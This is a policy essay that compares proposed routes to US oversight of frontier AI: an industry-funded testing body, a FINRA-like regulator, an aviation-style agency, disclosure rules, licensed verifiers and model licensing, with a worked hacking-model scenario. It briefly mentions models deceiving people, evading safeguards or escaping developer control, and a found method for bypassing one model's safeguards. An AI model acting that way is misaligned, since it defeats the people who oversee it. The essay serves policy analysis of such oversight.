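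| Route | First step | Who must agree to it | What triggers the next step | Who can block a model at the end | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Developers volunteer models up to 30 days before release | Developers and the US government | Tests that prove "effective and robust" | The body, by failing the model | Nobody declares the tests good enough |
| Treasury plan | A new body resembling FINRA | The White House | Not public | Not public | The White House loses interest |
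| Federal agency | Published risk reports and outside evaluation | Congress and the president | A decision by legislators as models and evaluators improve | The agency, or a court at its request | Congress passes only the disclosure rules |
| Rules for large developers | Disclosure by companies that spend enough on AI | A legislature | Better evidence about the risks | Left open | Companies disclose and nobody acts |
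| Licensed verifiers | The government sets goals and licenses private firms | A legislature, and firms willing to do the work | A law that makes their approval compulsory | The verifier, under government supervision | Verifiers find few clients, or please them too much |
| Licensed models | Safety standards, registration and reporting | A legislature | Standards clear enough to judge an application | The licensing authority | The standards stay too vague |

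### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July 2026 for a body that would test frontier models for hacking ability, biological threats, and attempts to deceive people or evade safeguards. Models would count as frontier based on their benchmark scores, so a start-up with a weaker model would be exempt, but a Chinese or freely downloadable model that scored high enough would be covered. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

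Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready. Developers would provide most of the money and some of the board members, so they would have many chances to argue that the tests needed another year. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, which would make it harder for developers to get such a delay. He hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December.

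The Treasury's version dates from the same week. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. Officials hoped to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking as well as developers who wanted more predictable rules after the Fable 5 suspension. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do.

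The plan's status is uncertain. By mid-September, the Treasury wanted the body to report to one of its officials, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. That month Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Trump then endorsed "self-policing" by the companies, and no later decision on the Treasury's plan is easy to find. The Super Intelligence Force could revive the plan in its coming report to the president.

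### How FINRA works

Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means the industry funds and partly runs it, and it makes and enforces rules under government supervision. Thomas describes four features that separate it from a voluntary club.

- **Membership is compulsory.** A brokerage firm has to join before it can trade securities.
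- **Members pay for it.** Industry fees provide a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. With just over 3,000 member firms, that averages about $430,000 each.
- **The SEC controls the rules.** A major rule change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.
- **FINRA can punish members.** It can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it for good. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

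The SEC also decides how FINRA must compose its board, and currently requires a majority of directors from outside the industry.

Compulsory membership largely reverses a regulator's dependence on the firms it oversees. FINRA needs its members' fees, but a firm that stopped paying would lose its business, so no single firm can threaten to leave. In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer that withdrew would lose little except some prestige. If a dozen developers shared the costs equally, its withdrawal would also cut the budget by a twelfth.

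Hassabis's plan would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers, but rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. FINRA can set common standards for competing firms because Congress wrote the system into law. A voluntary AI body would lack that protection, so it might be unable to organise a slowdown during the years when it had no other power.

The SEC's supervision has not prevented scandals. In 1994 researchers found that many dealers were avoiding certain share prices, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. FINRA also failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud, and afterwards created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas thinks a new body could learn from these failures. He would let the supervising agency itself sue if the AI body failed to act against a member.

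The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, whereas an AI body with early access to every frontier model would become a leading target for spies. Its three writers, two of them former government AI officials, would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who define what "safe" means.

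### A federal agency modelled on aviation

Amodei disagrees with Hassabis mainly about who should hold final authority. Amodei wants the government to hold it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

He defends his company's earlier support for disclosure laws as a deliberate first stage. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen under its own voluntary policy, and that unimportant requirements could easily take up 95% of compliance effort. By June 2026 he thought the risks were definite enough for binding rules.

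Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a framework published with his essay. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of that report. Anthropic offers legislators several options for stopping dangerous models and suggests they could begin with a lighter one. The strongest would let an agency seek fines, bar a developer from releasing more models until it corrected its violations, or restrict a model already in use.

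One safeguard Anthropic suggests would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Officials could not act on their own assessment of the risk. If the developer and the evaluator both called a model safe, officials who disagreed would have to show that the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or short of time or access. Much would then depend on who chose the evaluator, and Anthropic proposes pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment of evaluators.

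In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework, is not on that list. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It could apparently no longer shut down a model by letter, as it did with Fable 5.

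OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, proposes a weaker final stage. Its evaluator could not block any deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out a second sequence. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate how fast they advance. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. Each step needs the consent of more parties than the one before, so the sequence could easily stop after the first. Anthropic was able to commit to the first step on its own and did so, and OpenAI has also taken it. The second requires the agreement of Anthropic's rivals and, because of competition law, probably a government's permission. The third would have to include China.

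### Rules for companies, with disclosure first

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin by criticizing bills such as SB 1047 for selecting models by the computing power used to train them. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer at the frontier. It can also miss dangerous systems, because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and on the computing power used to run it.

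They would therefore apply a law to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. The rules can then cover everything a company does, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so a law about releases would not have covered it, but a law about the company might have. The law would not cover a small company that builds something dangerous without spending above the threshold.

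Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task for now is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, which makes disclosure the natural first step. They don't say which duties should follow. Their plan gives nobody the power to block a model and includes no event that would make legislators create that power, so a government could follow it indefinitely while only collecting risk reports. Anthropic's framework combines compute and financial thresholds. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

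### Licences for verifiers or for models

Hadfield and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) call their proposal "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as no model giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon. It then licenses private firms to work out how to achieve those outcomes, and requires each developer to buy oversight from one of these firms. The firms compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

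California has taken something like the first step by setting up registration for AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Amodei accepts regulatory markets as one way to organise the testing he wants. Thomas objects that a government can't tell whether verifiers are producing valid results unless it develops and runs its own tests, which would duplicate their work. He would rather have a single industry body do the audits, or have the government check the verifiers' procedures, which are easier to inspect than outcomes.

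In 2023, Anderljung went further with co-authors including Hadfield, Jade Leung (who later joined Britain's testing institute) and Miles Brundage (then at OpenAI). They wanted three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and a way to make developers comply. For the third, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisor that punishes violations, and requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a frontier model or perhaps even before training one.

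Licensing needs the most preparation because an official must be able to say what would satisfy the standard. Without a clear standard, the authority either approves everything or refuses models for reasons it can't defend in court. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that could block a model's release, according to Gadinis. This is probably the closest thing to licensing in Congress.

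### A hacking model 20 days from launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 20 days, and a test shows that it can break into well-defended networks without help.

In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body might already have had the model for ten days, if the developer had volunteered it. The body could confirm the result and press for better safeguards, but the developer could still launch on time. In the last stage, the developer could not launch in the United States until the model passed. Hassabis doesn't explain what would happen if the testers needed 40 days. His rule covers only deployment in the US market, so the developer could presumably keep running the model on its own computers.

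Under the disclosure rules in Anthropic's June framework, the agency might learn of the result only on launch day. The developer has to publish its test results when it deploys a model and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's definition of an incident covers stolen or maliciously altered models, actual harm, and certain cases of lost control or deception, so a dangerous ability by itself would not have to be reported as one.

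The November draft bill would require an earlier warning. A registered evaluator who saw the result and judged the risk imminent would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, leaving about 17 days before launch. The Department would then have to persuade a judge that the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. The developer would reply that its filters block dangerous requests, and the judge would have to decide how reliable they are. If the judge had not ruled by launch day, the model would go on sale unless the law allowed a temporary order. Anthropic's June framework suggests allowing such orders for imminent catastrophes and reversing them automatically if a court doesn't uphold them in time.

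With licensing, the regulator would receive a report in the first stage but have no power to act on it. In the last stage, the developer would have to wait for a licence until officials were satisfied, however long that took.

The routes therefore differ most when nobody has reached a decision by launch day. The developer can release the model if a court is still deliberating, but not if a licensing office is. In 1962, American drug law switched from allowing new drugs onto the market by default to keeping them off it. Release by default is especially risky for a model whose weights anyone can download, because no later ruling can recall the copies.

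### Critics of any new regulator

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, opposes any of these routes that end in an agency. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicts long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints.

A rough calculation can test the fear of queues. If five developers each release a major model every 110 days, a regulator receives about 17 a year. If each review takes 30 days, fewer than two models are under review on average. An office that could review three or four at once should therefore rarely make a developer wait for a free tester, though retesting a failed model would take longer. Sacks has a stronger point about China. An American rule can keep a Chinese model off the US market, but it can't stop the developer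 from building it or users elsewhere from misusing it.

"We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," Bessent told the House committee, arguing that it would stop innovation. His concern is in tension with his own department's plan to give industry a larger part in setting safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would also be accused of regulatory capture, and said his plan went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

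Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that the president would control a regulator. He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could therefore dismiss an official for blocking a model. Gadinis wants an independent board to write standards and a corps of auditors to check that companies follow them. His objection is a good reason to involve judges, as Anthropic's draft does. It is less persuasive as an argument against having any agency, because auditors can report that a company broke a standard but need someone else's authority to stop the release.

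Other critics think the proposed bodies would be too weak. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards. That would rule out a body whose members help write their own rules, even under supervision.

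### The case for stages

Opposition from both sides is one reason to start with a voluntary body, which needs no vote. Supporters also expect to gain experience, trust and capacity from it.

A testing body would first gain experience through voluntary tests because the science of testing is young. Benchmarks become less informative as models master them, and the results often contain unreported errors. Early mistakes on voluntary tests would embarrass the body, but if its tests had legal force, the same mistakes could lead it to ban a harmless model or certify a dangerous one. Voluntary testing has already produced some useful work. Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general method for getting around its safeguards, and published the result. In spring 2026, METR spent a month with unreleased models from four developers.

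Developers could come to trust the testers after seeing that they kept the developers' secrets and met deadlines. Building capacity takes time whatever the law requires, because few people can do the work and most of them work at the companies.

Accounting offers an example of a voluntary body that matured. Gadinis recounts that professional associations set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards, and that it operated as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms, and in 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The improvement took 28 years and depended on an outside authority, the SEC, that could withhold the recognition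 the committee wanted.

FINRA itself developed no faster. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form the kind of association FINRA descends from, but it was 1983 before Congress required nearly all brokers to join one.

### The case against

A voluntary stage can become permanent because self-regulation removes some of the pressure for a law. Developers also get the reassurance of testing without risking a ban, so they have little reason to ask for more regulation. When Trump's June order created a voluntary review, Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that having "only a voluntary regime" would endanger banks and national security, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Six months later the review was still voluntary. The September accord raised the possibility of future regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights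 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but the accord gives no date for it.

Dangerous capabilities may also arrive before testing becomes compulsory. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. If his proposed body opened in January 2027, tested voluntarily for a year, and then waited six months for a law, compulsory testing would begin in mid-2028, after those 18 months end in January 2028.

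Waiting may even make testing harder. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that oversight gets more difficult as models get more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If a body spent three years learning to test one generation of models, its methods might not work on the next.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose AI would cause 100 units of harm a year without oversight, and that voluntary testing would prevent 20 of them, a hastily written law 50, and a law based on a year's experience 80.

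| Plan | Harm prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Voluntary for one year, then a good law | 340 |
| Hasty law that nobody improves | 250 |
| Voluntary stage that never ends | 100 |
| Hasty law, improved after one year | 370 |

With these figures, starting voluntarily is better than a hasty law that is never improved only if the chance of getting the good law on time is above 62.5%. That condition is hard to meet in a Congress that has passed no comparable law so far. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

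The last plan in the table does best because it has stages and is binding from the start. Whether it is realistic depends on how easily the law can change. Amodei's point about wasted compliance applies most strongly to statutes that fix detailed tests, since amending them takes another vote. It applies much less to a statute that requires testing and lets a supervised body revise the tests every few months, as FINRA revises its rules. The better reason to start with a voluntary body is that a binding law may be impossible to pass now. In that case, a voluntary body is worth having as long as creating it doesn't make the law less likely.

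### Dates, triggers and reserve powers

The simplest way to stop a first stage from becoming the last is to set a fixed date for the next one. Congress could create a voluntary review and make passing it mandatory for release from 1 July 2028, unless a new law postpones the change. Developers who wanted to keep the review voluntary would then have to get Congress to pass a new law rather than just block one, and a president who agreed with them could not stop the change with a veto. Anthropic's six-month deadline for outside evaluation is a small version of this. The danger is that the testers won't be ready by the date and legislators will postpone it repeatedly.

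An automatic trigger ties the next stage to an event. The event could be the first model passing a stated capability threshold, but Anthropic's own experience suggests that people would argue about whether a model had passed it. Events that everyone can observe make better triggers. For example, review could become compulsory as soon as any large developer refused it. Hassabis's "effective and robust" could mean that the body had reviewed ten models and a second team had repeated the tests and reached the same conclusion about nine of them. Developers should not pay the second team, because they could then delay the trigger by keeping the team short of staff.

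Reserve powers exist from the first day, but officials use them only if cooperation fails. A law might let a regulator delay a release for 30 days after an alarming result and require a judge to review the decision within that time. In the hacking example, the standards body could then do more than plead with the developer, even in its first month. Developers would also cooperate more readily with a tester if refusing had consequences. The limits on such a power matter as much as the power itself. The Fable 5 suspension, for example, had no published criteria and no appeal. Anthropic suggests holding all models of equal capability to the same standards and giving developers a fast route to court.

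Congress also has bargaining power because the companies want a single national rule in place of several state laws. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws on frontier AI only with a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and the organisations that signed ARI's letter oppose trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Anthropic's November draft would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, so whether it meets the June condition depends on how strong one judges the draft to be. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, has joined calls for government power to halt the most dangerous models, so industry doesn't uniformly oppose the final stage.

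The offer could be more effective if federal law overrode the state laws only when testing became compulsory. California, New York and Illinois would keep their laws until then, and the developers most annoyed by them would have a reason to help get the tests ready. If the override took effect at the beginning of the voluntary stage, the companies would already have what they wanted and could spend the following years resisting the next step.
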